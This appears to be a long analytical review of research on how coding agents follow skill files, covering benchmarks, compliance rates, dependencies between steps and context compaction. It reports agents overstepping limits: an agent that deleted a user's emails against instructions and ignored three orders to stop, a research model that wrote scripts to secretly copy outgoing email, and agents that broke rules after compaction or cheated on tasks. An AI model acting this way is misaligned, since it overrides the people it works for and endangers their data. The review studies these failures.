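The kappa between the judge and the automatic check is 0.09, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The kappa in *SkillForgeBench* is about 0.90. The judge applied a stricter standard than the automatic check, so the low kappa doesn't show which was wrong.

Many audits check the cases that a judge flagged, so they reveal little about the cases it missed. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), people reviewed all 131 cases in which an agent had succeeded while apparently violating the required procedure, and confirmed 92–95% of the judge's findings. That review could not show how many violations the judge had missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that researchers should use a judge's known miss rate to correct their results. For example, if a judge reports skipped backups in 10% of runs, raises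 no false alarms and catches half of the real cases, the true rate is 20%.

### What agents do after opening the skill

The next table gives the results of Han and colleagues for runs in which the agent opened the skill.

| Model | Compliance, Claude Code | Boundary, Claude Code | Compliance, Codex | Boundary, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
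| GPT-5.5 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The highest compliance is about 0.64, so even the best models left more than a third of the weighted requirements unmet after opening the file that contained them.

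Agents meet some of a skill's requirements without reading it. Han and colleagues also give each model's average compliance over all runs, so we can calculate its compliance in the runs where it didn't open the skill. For the four models that seldom opened skills in Claude Code, this was 0.37 to 0.38, only about 0.2 to 0.27 lower than when they opened the skill. The opened and unopened runs involve different tasks, so this difference is not a clean estimate of the file's effect. Still, without reading the skill, the agents met over a third of the requirements that were supposed to depend on it. The filter may have failed to remove some requirements that are ordinary good practice, and the skill's description, which the agent can always see, may have revealed some of the procedure.

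Boundary scores are higher than compliance scores in all but two of the table's comparisons. Han and colleagues conclude that models find it easier to avoid forbidden actions than to complete a whole workflow. That is plausible, but it is also easier to score well on prohibitions by accident. An agent that gives up after two steps has met few requirements and probably broken no prohibitions. A high boundary score also may not be due to the skill's text. Kimi-K2.6 in Claude Code averaged 0.58 on boundary over all runs but 0.46 over the runs in which it opened the skill, so it respected prohibitions more often when it had not opened the skill.

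Compliance also varied with the kind of skill. It was highest for file processing, databases and data science, where skills tend to name a tool, a format or a definite operation, and lower for business analysis and software architecture, which involve more open-ended planning. In the security category, agents carried out the prescribed steps reasonably well but had their lowest boundary scores. Concrete procedures may score higher partly because of how compliance is measured, since a program can check whether the agent called a named tool, while a judge has to interpret whether it "considered the alternatives". A person reading the migration skill can be fairly confident that the agent will carry out the steps with a script attached, but the evidence comes from averages over whole categories, not tests of individual steps.

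The top-scoring model depended on the harness. GPT-5.5 had the highest combined score in Claude Code, at 0.613, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest in Codex, at 0.559. GPT-5.5 opened the skill about equally often in both harnesses, but its compliance fell from 0.63 in Claude Code to 0.49 in Codex, even though the same company makes Codex and GPT-5.5. Runs were limited to 80 turns in Codex and 120 in Claude Code, partly because the harnesses count turns differently, so some Codex runs may have ended before the later steps. Whatever the cause, a compliance rate from one harness is weak evidence about compliance in another. Even for Claude Opus 4.8, the most consistent model, scores on the same tasks in the two harnesses had a correlation of only 0.65. For Kimi-K2.6, the correlation was 0.28.

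(The combined scores of some weaker models need caution for another reason. GLM-5.1 in Claude Code has a score of 0.267 in one table of the paper and 0.202 in another.)

### Is half a procedure worse than none?

Low compliance with a skill makes it harder to predict what an agent will do, and Han and colleagues argue that it also hurts the agent's performance on the task. They took 779 Claude Code runs in which the agent had opened the skill, and paired each with a run of the same model on the same task with no skills available. They then grouped the pairs by the combined score of the run with the skill. Agents completed less of the task with the skill than without it when that score was below about 0.5, and more when it was above.

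Their explanation is that the agent commits to the skill's tools or format and then fails to finish the job. The result is neither what the skill prescribes nor what the model would have produced without it. With the migration skill, for example, an agent might rewrite the change in the form the dry run needs, abandon the dry run, and apply a half-converted script to the live database.

Task difficulty is an obvious alternative explanation, but pairing the runs rules out the simplest version of it. A task that is too hard for the model is too hard in both runs, so the difference between their results is close to zero, and difficulty of that kind can't make it negative.

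Even with the pairing, the comparison can mislead, because the researchers sorted the pairs by a combined score that depends on what happened during the run with the skill. Suppose a skill has no effect, and agents succeed 60% of the time with or without it. In the other 40% of runs, something goes wrong halfway, such as a command that hangs, and the agent finishes neither the task nor the skill's steps. These failed runs get low combined scores. Their partners without the skill still succeed 60% of the time, so the low-scoring group shows a loss of 60 percentage points. The high-scoring runs all succeed, while their partners succeed 60% of the time, so that group shows a gain of 40 points. The average effect is zero, but a graph of these results would cross from loss to gain, as the published one does.

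The crossing point near 0.5 is less precise than it looks, because the effect of luck depends on task difficulty. When the model always or never solves a task, luck can do little to separate the two runs. On a moderately difficult task, the model's success varies between attempts, so sorting by how well one attempt went will produce a large apparent effect. Judging errors could add to the imprecision, since Han and colleagues found that repeated scorings disagreed most for runs with middling scores.

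*Skill Following* (2026) examined programming tasks that a model solved without a skill but got wrong after retrieving one. Auditors found that DeepSeek-V3.2 had handled the skill appropriately in only 13% of these cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 10%. Incomplete or careless use may have caused the failures, but the audit doesn't establish this because it covered only failed runs, and careless use might be just as common in successful ones.

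In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) examine nearly 6,000 runs on office tasks and identify cases in which the skill's procedure overrides the agent's reading of its input or suppresses checks the agent would otherwise make on its output. An agent could therefore do worse by following such a skill perfectly.

The hypothesis that half a procedure is worse than none is therefore reasonable but weakly supported. Han and colleagues only observed how much of the procedure each agent followed. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to control how much of it each agent receives, for instance by giving one group the full skill, another the first half and a third nothing.

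### When the steps depend on one another

A checklist that treats requirements as separate items misses the dependencies between them, such as the need to make a backup before changing the live database.

Researchers were testing such dependencies before SKILL.md files existed. In *SOPBench*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote customer-service procedures as both prose and code, across seven domains such as banking and healthcare. The agent received the prose, and the code served as the answer key for more than 900 test cases. *AgentOrca* (2025), the first version of the same paper, explains the checks in detail. A run passes only if the agent broke no constraint, left the database in the right final state, and made the required checks before the main action. An agent that correctly refuses a bank transfer without looking up the balance fails, because it guessed. Skipped or misordered checks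 were the most common error. Most of the stronger models passed 30–50% of cases, and reasoning models such as o4-mini-high did better.

Those models are now old, but the benchmark is still in use. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran six models on it in *Compile, Then Page*. The benchmark's main limitation for this question is that its procedures are in the agent's instructions from the start and have a simple structure that translates easily into code, whereas public skills are messier.

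*SLBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to real skill files. It calls each instruction in a skill a clause and distinguishes eight ways clauses can depend on each other.

| Relation | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Something must be true before an action is allowed | The agent sends an email before anyone approves it |
| Postcondition | An action is incomplete until a follow-up happens | The agent processes patient notes and leaves them on disk |
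| Constraint | An action is allowed only within a limit | The agent writes raw SQL where the skill forbids it |
| Conjunction | Several obligations apply together | The agent writes a migration for MySQL but not for SQLite |
| Fallback | An instruction applies only after another fails | The agent continues a failing deployment and does not roll back |
| Exception | A special case replaces the default | The agent uses the emergency route for a routine fix |
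| Override | A stronger clause beats a weaker one | The agent accepts an override despite a critical blocker |
| Conflict | Two clauses cannot both be satisfied | The agent edits code during a read-only review |

To build the tests, Chen and colleagues sampled 5,224 skills from a public market. A model split the skills into clauses, recorded when each clause applied and what it required, and labeled the relations between clauses. About 70% of the sampled skills contained at least one relation. That figure is a poor guide to skills in general, because the researchers chose many of their search terms, such as "approval" and "rollback", to find skills with dependencies. It also treats skills that were never successfully analyzed as having no relations. Of the 3,751 skills that were analyzed, 97% contained at least one relation.

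They then selected relations whose violation would cause real trouble and leave visible evidence, and ended up with 86 test cases. Each case has a plausible user request, a small set of project files and a program that grades the outcome. Many requests include mildly pressuring phrases such as "unblock this".

In one case, a skill for scheduling automatic jobs required the agent to confirm what it did after creating a schedule and give the schedule's ID. The user said a daily summary had already been approved, and asked the agent to register it and write a handoff file for the next shift. Codex with GPT-5.5 created the schedule and wrote the file but left out the ID. The grader searched the file for an ID, found none and recorded a postcondition violation. The paper calls all violations "unsafe", including both missing IDs and leaked medical notes.

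The table gives the failure rates as percentages. The number of cases for each relation is inferred from the published rates. The GPT models ran in Codex and the Claude models in Claude Code.

| | Cases | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.3-Codex | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All violations** | 86 | 70 | 57 | 40 | 53 | 43 | 35 |
| **Inconclusive** | 86 | 0 | 9 | 28 | 10 | 13 | 35 |
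| Precondition | 21 | 79 | 86 | 76 | 76 | 57 | 38 |
| Constraint | 23 | 80 | 61 | 9 | 61 | 39 | 35 |
| Postcondition | 11 | 57 | 45 | 36 | 45 | 36 | 50 |
| Fallback | 11 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 9 | 18 | 14 |
| Exception | 6 | 57 | 50 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Conflict | 6 | 67 | 50 | 67 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Conjunction | 4 | 33 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Override | 4 | 100 | 75 | 75 | 50 | 50 | 25 |

The precondition violations are the most worrying result for someone who relies on the migration skill, because the backup and the dry run are both preconditions. Five of the six models violated preconditions in more than half of the cases. They failed to use a fallback much less often. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents may stop when the main route fails, or that the fallback instructions in these cases are easier to notice. The bottom four rows have too few cases to support firm conclusions, since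 one override case changes the rate by 25 percentage points.

The ranking of models is also uncertain. Opus 4.7 has the fewest violations but the most inconclusive runs, in which the grader found too little evidence either way. Excluding those runs, Opus 4.7 violated the relation in 54% of cases, compared with 49% for Sonnet 4.6. The overall percentages for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 don't correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 86 but do fit a total of 57, so these two models may have been scored on a smaller set.

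The grader's rules also affect the level. When a run contains evidence of both a violation and proper conduct, the grader records a violation. In a rerun of 16 cases with Sonnet 4.6, six contained such mixed evidence, and giving priority to the evidence of proper conduct would have lowered the violation rate from 37.5% to 18.8%. The grader's stricter rule seems right for most of these runs. In one of them, the agent wrote a changelog with all the expected phrases but committed the change itself, although the skill required it to leave commits to another tool.

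Chen and colleagues chose cases that were likely to provoke failures, so these rates don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. The failures show that an agent can have a skill's full text, complete the visible part of the job and still break the dependency that made the procedure safe.

Unclear writing could explain some of the failures. Chen and colleagues gave 12 of the cases to three human annotators, who rated none of the skills as ambiguous. But the annotators could see the intended relation and the correct behavior, which makes a text look clearer than it would to a new reader. In a more informative experiment, the researchers rewrote the 12 skills to make conditions and priorities stand out, kept the policies the same, and ran Codex with GPT-5.5 again. Violations fell from 11 cases to 5. Two of the other six became clearly safe, and four became inconclusive, although a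 manual review found that the agent had avoided the original mistake in all four. In one of the five remaining violations, the skill required a test in a staging environment first, but the agent edited the production workflow files anyway.

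## Why do steps drop out of long procedures?

An agent that rarely skips a step can still fail to complete most long procedures, because each step is another chance to skip one. If it carries out each step with probability p, independently of the other steps, it carries out all n steps with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.95, it completes the six-step migration skill 74% of the time but a twenty-step procedure only 36% of the time. At p = 0.62, close to the average compliance of the better models once they have opened a skill, it completes a five-step procedure 9% of the time.

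The assumption that steps are omitted independently is doubtful. Suppose an agent carries out each of twenty steps in 95% of runs. If its omissions all fall in the same 5% of runs, perhaps because it lost the skill's text early on, it completes the procedure in the other 95%. If it instead omits one step in every run, omitting each step equally often, it never completes the procedure. Each step's rate is the same in both cases, so an average compliance rate is weak evidence of how many runs are complete.

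Checks and retries also change the calculation. Suppose a check catches 80% of omissions, and the agent then completes the missing step with the usual probability of 0.95. The probability for each step rises to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.988, and the agent completes all twenty steps 79% of the time instead of 36%. But the check has to come before the omission does any harm. The calculation also assumes that the check doesn't fail for the same reason as the step, and an agent that has lost track of a requirement probably won't check for it either.

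### Requirements lost in a long context

*How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts* (July 2026) tests whether the surrounding text makes an agent drop requirements. The researchers gave Codex, running GPT-5.4-mini, a code-audit workflow derived from production work. They kept the task and its 24 checks fixed, varied only the other material in the context, and ran each condition ten times.

| Context | Length in characters | Runs passed |
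|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10,991 | 8 of 10 |
| Long, with relevant material | 299,140 | 3 of 10 |
| Long, with irrelevant material | 299,140 | 3 of 10 |

The irrelevant material did as much harm as the relevant material, which suggests that extra text can be harmful even when it doesn't compete with the skill's instructions. Length seemed to matter little when agents were choosing skills, but it may matter more when an agent has to keep track of two dozen requirements while working.

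Ten runs per condition can't establish much, though. The 95% confidence intervals for the true pass rate overlap, at roughly 44–97% in the clean context and 7–65% in each long one. If context made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time (p = 0.0698). Combining the two long conditions into 6 passes out of 20 gives a p-value of about 0.02, but this overstates the evidence because the runs were grouped after the results were known. Every run of a second task passed, long or short, so there is no general length at which skills stop working.

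The agents still met more than 92% of the requirements in both long conditions. With 24 checks, that is fewer than two omissions per run on average, yet most runs failed. Predicting a complete audit would therefore usually have been wrong, even though the agents were likely to do any given step. The results fit the compounding formula reasonably well, since 0.92²⁴ is about 14% and 0.95²⁴ is about 29%. This only weakly supports independence, because three passes in ten are compatible with a wide range of rates.

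Other researchers have found that models become less accurate in longer contexts even when all the necessary information is still there, an effect known as context rot. *Slipstream* (2026) cites reported losses of 13.9% to 85%, a wide range that suggests the effect depends heavily on the task. Longer contexts often involve more work, too. In *WitnessGym* (2026), where agents write tests that expose a known bug, Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded in 80% of cases with short execution contexts and 52% with long ones. The longer cases also required the agent to reconstruct more intermediate states, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. The code-audit study, which used irrelevant padding, comes closer to isolating it but had far fewer runs.

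That study sorts failures into four classes by where they first become visible: lost requirements, drift during editing, failed checking, and faults in the evaluator or runtime that the agent didn't cause. A failure may begin before it becomes visible. For example, an agent may lose a requirement early but still appear compliant until the final check.

### Edits that undo earlier work, and checks that miss it

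An agent can meet a requirement and then undo it while working on something else. In the migration example, the agent might complete every step and still leave CHANGES.md wrong, because it recorded the new column there, then changed the column's type after a test failed and didn't update the entry.

*Can AI Agents Detect and Repair Artifact Drift in Network Experiments?* (2026) measures a related ability: making linked files consistent when they contradict one another. Codex agents passed 98.9% of the simplest cases, where the contradiction was directly exposed, but only 26.3% of the most complex ones, which involved following or inferring relations across files. Recent models still failed some cases, with GPT-5.6 Sol passing 78.5% overall and Claude Sonnet 5 passing 80.0%. The files already disagree when each test begins, so the results don't show how often agents introduce contradictions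 themselves.

How well a final check catches such errors depends on its wording. In the code-audit study, all 10 runs with a detailed external checklist passed, compared with 5 of 10 runs with a generic self-check (p = 0.0325). A likely reason is that the checklist restates the requirements, while a generic instruction to check the work relies on the agent to remember them.

Agents may also carry out a check without achieving its purpose. *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (2026) examines failed attempts by agents using skills to find security flaws in the Linux kernel. In some failures, the agent had the relevant code but did not meaningfully analyze it. In others, it recognized that evidence was missing but investigated badly. Both kinds of failure might pass a checklist that only covered whether the agent had inspected the code.

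The way a skill ends can lead an agent to omit a check. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) compares a run with a skill to one without it. The skill ended with an instruction to commit and document the work, and the agent stopped there. Without the skill, the agent went on to do validation that the task's tests depended on. One pair of runs can't show how common the problem is. But since the SKILL.md format doesn't mark when a task is finished, an agent may treat the last written step as the end of the job and drop a step that the skill's author thought too obvious to write down.

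### Wrong turns in broad and deep procedures

Many procedures also branch, and an agent that misjudges where it is in the procedure can skip steps while believing that it is following the text.

*SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 397 tasks from 23 business scenarios at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. (SOP stands for standard operating procedure.) The instructions averaged 5,040 tokens, and the input was often a messy conversation with a customer. The model had to give the correct response or decision in a required format. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.2.

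The best of the 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning turned on, answered only 132 of the 397 tasks correctly, or 33%. The researchers examined the top three models' errors and found that about two-thirds of the wrong answers in a valid format involved "route blindness", their term for failing to stay on the prescribed path. These answers often also involved a misread conversation or a miscalculation.

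Route blindness took different forms in broad and deep procedures. In broad procedures, the models picked the wrong branch. These procedures had at most three levels, but a single decision could have more than ten options, and a scenario had 58 possible endpoints on average. In deep procedures, which had long chains of dependent steps, the models skipped some of the middle steps. Their written reasoning showed that they often treated a precondition as met when it wasn't. With the migration skill, for example, an agent might take the user's remark that "we looked at this on the test server last week" as proof that the dry run had taken place.

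Broad procedures were harder than deep ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 0.32 on the broad procedures and 0.64 on the deep ones, so the number of steps in a chain is an incomplete measure of difficulty. The formula pⁿ counts steps but ignores how many wrong options each step offers. However, the broad and deep tasks also differed in subject and kind of input, so the gap may not be due to breadth alone.

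In a follow-up experiment, the researchers simplified one scenario in stages. They first kept the whole procedure but asked about only one rule, and accuracy rose sharply. Cutting the procedure down to the text relevant to that rule then improved accuracy only a little more. The models could therefore find and apply one rule within the full text, but mostly failed when they had to combine it with the others. This suggests that the main obstacle in that scenario was the number of simultaneous demands rather than the amount of text.

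A scenario that required calculating a customer-service agent's response times showed a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4 was right 40% of the time on the original task, and all three models reached 90% when given the question without the procedure. In the remaining cases, they selected the wrong timestamps, but answered correctly when asked directly whether the segment they had chosen met the condition. These results are some reason to expect that giving an agent one step at a time would help.

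*SOP-Maze* is a limited guide to how agents behave today. The researchers chose inputs that business users had found troublesome, so the scores exaggerate ordinary failure rates, and the models date from 2025. But newer models make the same kind of mistake with preconditions, as the *SLBench* results showed. The two benchmarks are too different to show how much models improved in between, because the agents in *SLBench* used tools on project files, whereas the models in *SOP-Maze* only had to answer.

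### An instruction lost while cleaning an inbox

Compaction can remove an instruction from the context window. The best-known case outside a laboratory happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on her own computer and asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to."

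The agent began deleting Yue's emails without her approval. Willison describes screenshots that show her telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m. while it continued. She finally ran to the computer to shut it down. According to Fortune (2026), the same workflow had worked on a test inbox for weeks. Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which caused the agent to lose her instruction.

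Reports differ on how much the agent deleted. Fortune wrote that it deleted the entire inbox. The agent itself wrote that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, in a message reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* calls the event an attempted deletion.

The cause is also less certain than the event. When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it said that it did and had violated it. That seems to contradict her explanation, but the answer is poor evidence of what the context window contained earlier, because her question had just restated the rule. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue also told another user she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the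 agent's files, but might have missed something. And the loss of the first instruction doesn't explain why the agent continued after three new messages telling it to stop.

The case prompted Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, to recreate it with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They gave the agent a similar instruction, compacted the context once it exceeded 100,000 tokens, and then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorize deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards.

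The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the researchers restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Losing the instruction therefore explains much of the change but not all. In one session, the summary also changed the task description to deleting promotional and spam emails, which may make an agent more likely to delete emails even when it can see the instruction.

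The experiment shows that Yue's explanation is plausible, not that it is correct. It used one model, and its 100 sessions combined 20 random starts with five versions of the message, so they provide less evidence than 100 separate inboxes would.

### What a summary leaves out

Compaction could make agents break rules by deleting the rules or by disrupting the context in some other way. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) separated these possibilities. It gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. No model broke the rule when it was fully visible in the context. After compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

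Chen then wrote summaries with and without the rule and gave them to GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when he put it back. It also never broke the rule in the original, uncompressed context. This shows that deleting the rule is enough to cause violations. It doesn't rule out that much longer contexts also cause them, because the original was only about 5,900 tokens long.

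The model that writes the summary may matter more than the model that acts on it. In a test on five of the tasks, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. When Chen reduced the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that still included the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

He also found that compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system prompt, which the harness preserved, but raised them by 33 to 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user message, a memory entry or a tool's output. A skill's text typically arrives through a tool or as part of the conversation, so compaction can remove it unless the harness restores it. Compaction also raised violations of arbitrary company policies by 50 points, compared with 6 points for safety norms that models tend to respect anyway.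 An agent that has lost the migration skill's text may still run the tests out of habit, but it has little reason to update CHANGES.md.

Long sessions may involve many rounds of compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, followed agents rebuilding a program from scratch under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and no building on or wrapping the original. The summary prompt contained an explicit instruction to include constraints that should persist. Even so, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93, and the thirtieth 2.65.

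These losses depend on each other because each summary replaces the history, so the next one can't recover a missing rule. About one of the three rules remained after ten rounds, but almost nothing would have been left if every summary had dropped each surviving rule with the same 31% probability as the first. Differences between models probably explain much of this gap. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

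A missing rule doesn't always lead to a violation, or explain one. When agents cheated in these experiments, they started before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't have caused them to start. Task scores also don't show whether an agent has lost the rules. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness compacted their context early or late, because they could see how far they had got by rereading their own files, which contained the program but not the rules.

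Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions with 269 user constraints. The next summary kept 81% of the constraints overall. It lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. In controlled tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, summaries kept only 17% of constraints on average, probably because the researchers inserted unrelated rules at the start of very long histories and used mostly smaller open-weight models. In both studies, summaries often lost instructions about how to work, which make up most of a written skill.

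An agent can stray from its task even when it still has the right text. *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in November 2026. An internal research model was writing a document about health and fitness during a training run when the harness compacted its context. The summary described the task correctly, but the agent looked for a vehicle-expenses script that nobody had mentioned. It eventually wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized address, though the scripts never ran.

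Unlike an instruction in a chat, a written skill remains in a file on disk, so the agent or the harness can load it again after compaction. But SKILL.md doesn't record which steps the agent has completed. If the summary includes only "the migration is ready to apply", an agent that can see all six steps may still conclude that it has already made the backup.

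## Does the loaded text change what the agent achieves?

An agent can follow every step of the migration skill and still leave the database as it would have been without the skill. To find out whether a skill changes the result, researchers run ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component (here, the skill's text) and keep everything else the same. The simplest kind compares an agent's average score on a whole benchmark with and without skills. Stronger kinds count only the tasks on which the agent used a skill, replace the skill's text with other text, or choose at random which skills the agent gets.

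### A whole benchmark, with and without skills

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested 18 pairings of a model with a harness on 87 tasks from eight fields, including natural science, finance and software engineering. Every pairing attempted every task three times with the task's hand-picked skills available and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 pairings improved, but by very different amounts. The table shows seven of them, with gains calculated from unrounded rates. (OpenHands is an open-source harness.)

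| Model | Harness | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenHands | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 |
| GLM 5.1 | OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 |

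An agent that already passes 90% of tasks can gain at most 10 points, so Li and colleagues also express each gain as a share of the possible improvement:

g = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (1 − pass rate without)

This ratio is 0.197/0.532, or 37%, for GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the average is 25.5%. The gains also varied by field, from 28.8 points in natural science to 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics.

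These effects are large, but the 16.6-point average measures how much good skills help on tasks chosen partly because skills help with them. It doesn't estimate what a typical skill does for a typical task. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and contributors had to confirm that their task was much easier with the skills. The skills averaged 10.1 out of 12 on the researchers' quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general.

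On 13 of the 87 tasks, the pass rate fell when skills were available. Li and colleagues compared trajectories with and without skills on such tasks and describe three patterns of harm:

- The skill prescribes a heavier method than the task needs. In a task about adaptive cruise control, it steered agents toward an elaborate optimization procedure and away from a simpler route to a valid answer.
- The skill displaces a better strategy that the model would have used by default. In a task about scheduling exams, a generic recipe suppressed more direct coding.
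- The skill sends the agent to a tool that it can't debug. This happened in a task about writing detection rules for Suricata, a program that monitors network traffic.

The pass rates are weak evidence of harm. With 18 pairings and three attempts each, every task has 54 runs per condition, so the largest drop, 7.4 points, is only four runs. Two of the nine tasks that illustrate the patterns got worse by a single run. Among 87 tasks, a few drops of this size would probably occur by chance even if no skill did harm. The case for the three patterns therefore depends on the reading of the trajectories. The largest gains are much less likely to be due to chance. On one intrusion-detection task, agents passed none of the 54 runs without skills and 44 of 54 with them.

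In the benchmark, tasks with short skills gained 19.0 points and those with medium-length skills gained 21.5, while the five tasks with the longest skills gained only 0.7. Li and colleagues conclude that focused skills outperform exhaustive ones, but they did not test short and long versions of a skill on the same task. The tasks with long skills may be ones where written advice is less useful.

### Skills that nobody picked by hand

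In ordinary use, nobody picks three suitable skills for the agent before each task. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) removed this help in stages. They collected 34,198 public skills and ran three models on 84 of the SkillsBench tasks, three times per condition. In the first stage, the agent was given the hand-picked skills and told to load them. In the last, it had to search the collection for up to five skills, and the hand-picked ones were not included.

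| Skills available to the agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked, with an order to load them | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Hand-picked, loaded at the agent's discretion | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Found by search, hand-picked skills included | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Found by search, hand-picked skills excluded | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| None | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

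For Claude Opus 4.6, the gain over having no skills shrinks from 20.0 points to 3.0. The other two models, Kimi and Qwen, score slightly lower than they do without skills. Liu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant skills can mislead weaker models, but the losses are too small to support this. Each condition has 252 runs, so Kimi's loss is about five runs and Qwen's is two. It is more accurate to say that the results at the bottom of the table show no detectable gain than that they show harm.

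Part of the decline occurs because the hand-picked skills fit their tasks so closely. In one task, the agent must find the days on which rivers flooded at certain measuring stations. The task's three skills explain how to download the water levels, where to find the flood thresholds, and how to count the days. Liu and colleagues consider these skills together nearly a solution guide. In the main SkillsBench results, the pass rate on this task rises from 1.9% to 68.5% with skills. The benchmark's rules forbid skills that contain expected answers, task-specific constants or the exact commands that solve the task, and an automatic check looks for them. A skill can follow these rules and still fit one kind of problem so well that few public skills could replace it.

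A small average gain could mean that the skills had no effect, or that they were useful but the agent rarely loaded them. When the hand-picked skills were missing, Claude loaded a skill in only 16.3% of runs. If skills affect only the runs that load them, an overall gain of 3.0 points would mean a gain of about 18 points in those runs. Qwen loaded a skill in 54.8% of runs and still gained nothing, so the skills themselves were probably of little use to it.

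Public skills did somewhat better on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 general command-line tasks without hand-picked skills. With skills found by search, Claude's pass rate rose from 57.7% to 61.4% and Kimi's from 46.6% to 50.6%, while Qwen's fell from 44.7% to 44.2%. Liu and colleagues then had each agent rewrite the skills it had found to suit the task, and the pass rates rose to 65.5%, 56.2% and 49.1%. But each agent attempted the task once before rewriting the skills. The agents without skills had no such practice run, which they would need for a fair test of the rewritten text.

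### Only the tasks where the agent retrieved a skill

It can be misleading to compare the runs in which an agent opened a skill with those in which it didn't, even though this avoids diluting the effect. In the SkillsBench data, Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands passed 68.7% of the runs in which it opened a skill. Its overall rate implies that it passed about 34% of the others, so opening a skill seems to double its chances. But by the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code passed about 55% of the runs in which it left the skills unread, compared with 43% of all runs when it had no skills available. Unread skills are unlikely to explain that difference, and the agent probably left them unread on easier tasks.

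Comparing runs of the same task removes this bias. *Skill Following* pairs runs with and without access to a skill library, and keeps only the pairs in which the agent searched the library and received at least one skill.

As an invented example, suppose an agent attempts 80 database tasks and retrieves a skill on 40 of them.

| Tasks | Solved without skills | Solved with skills |
|---|---|---|
| 40 on which the agent retrieved a skill | 36 | 32 |
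| 40 on which it did not | 24 | 25 |

On the 40 tasks for which the agent retrieved a skill, it solved 90% without any skills and 80% with them. With skills, it solved 3 tasks that it had previously failed and failed 7 that it had previously solved. The right-hand column shows that the agent solved only 62.5% of the remaining tasks, but the 17.5-point gap is not evidence that retrieval helped. The agent's 90% success rate without skills indicates that the tasks with retrieval were easier to begin with.

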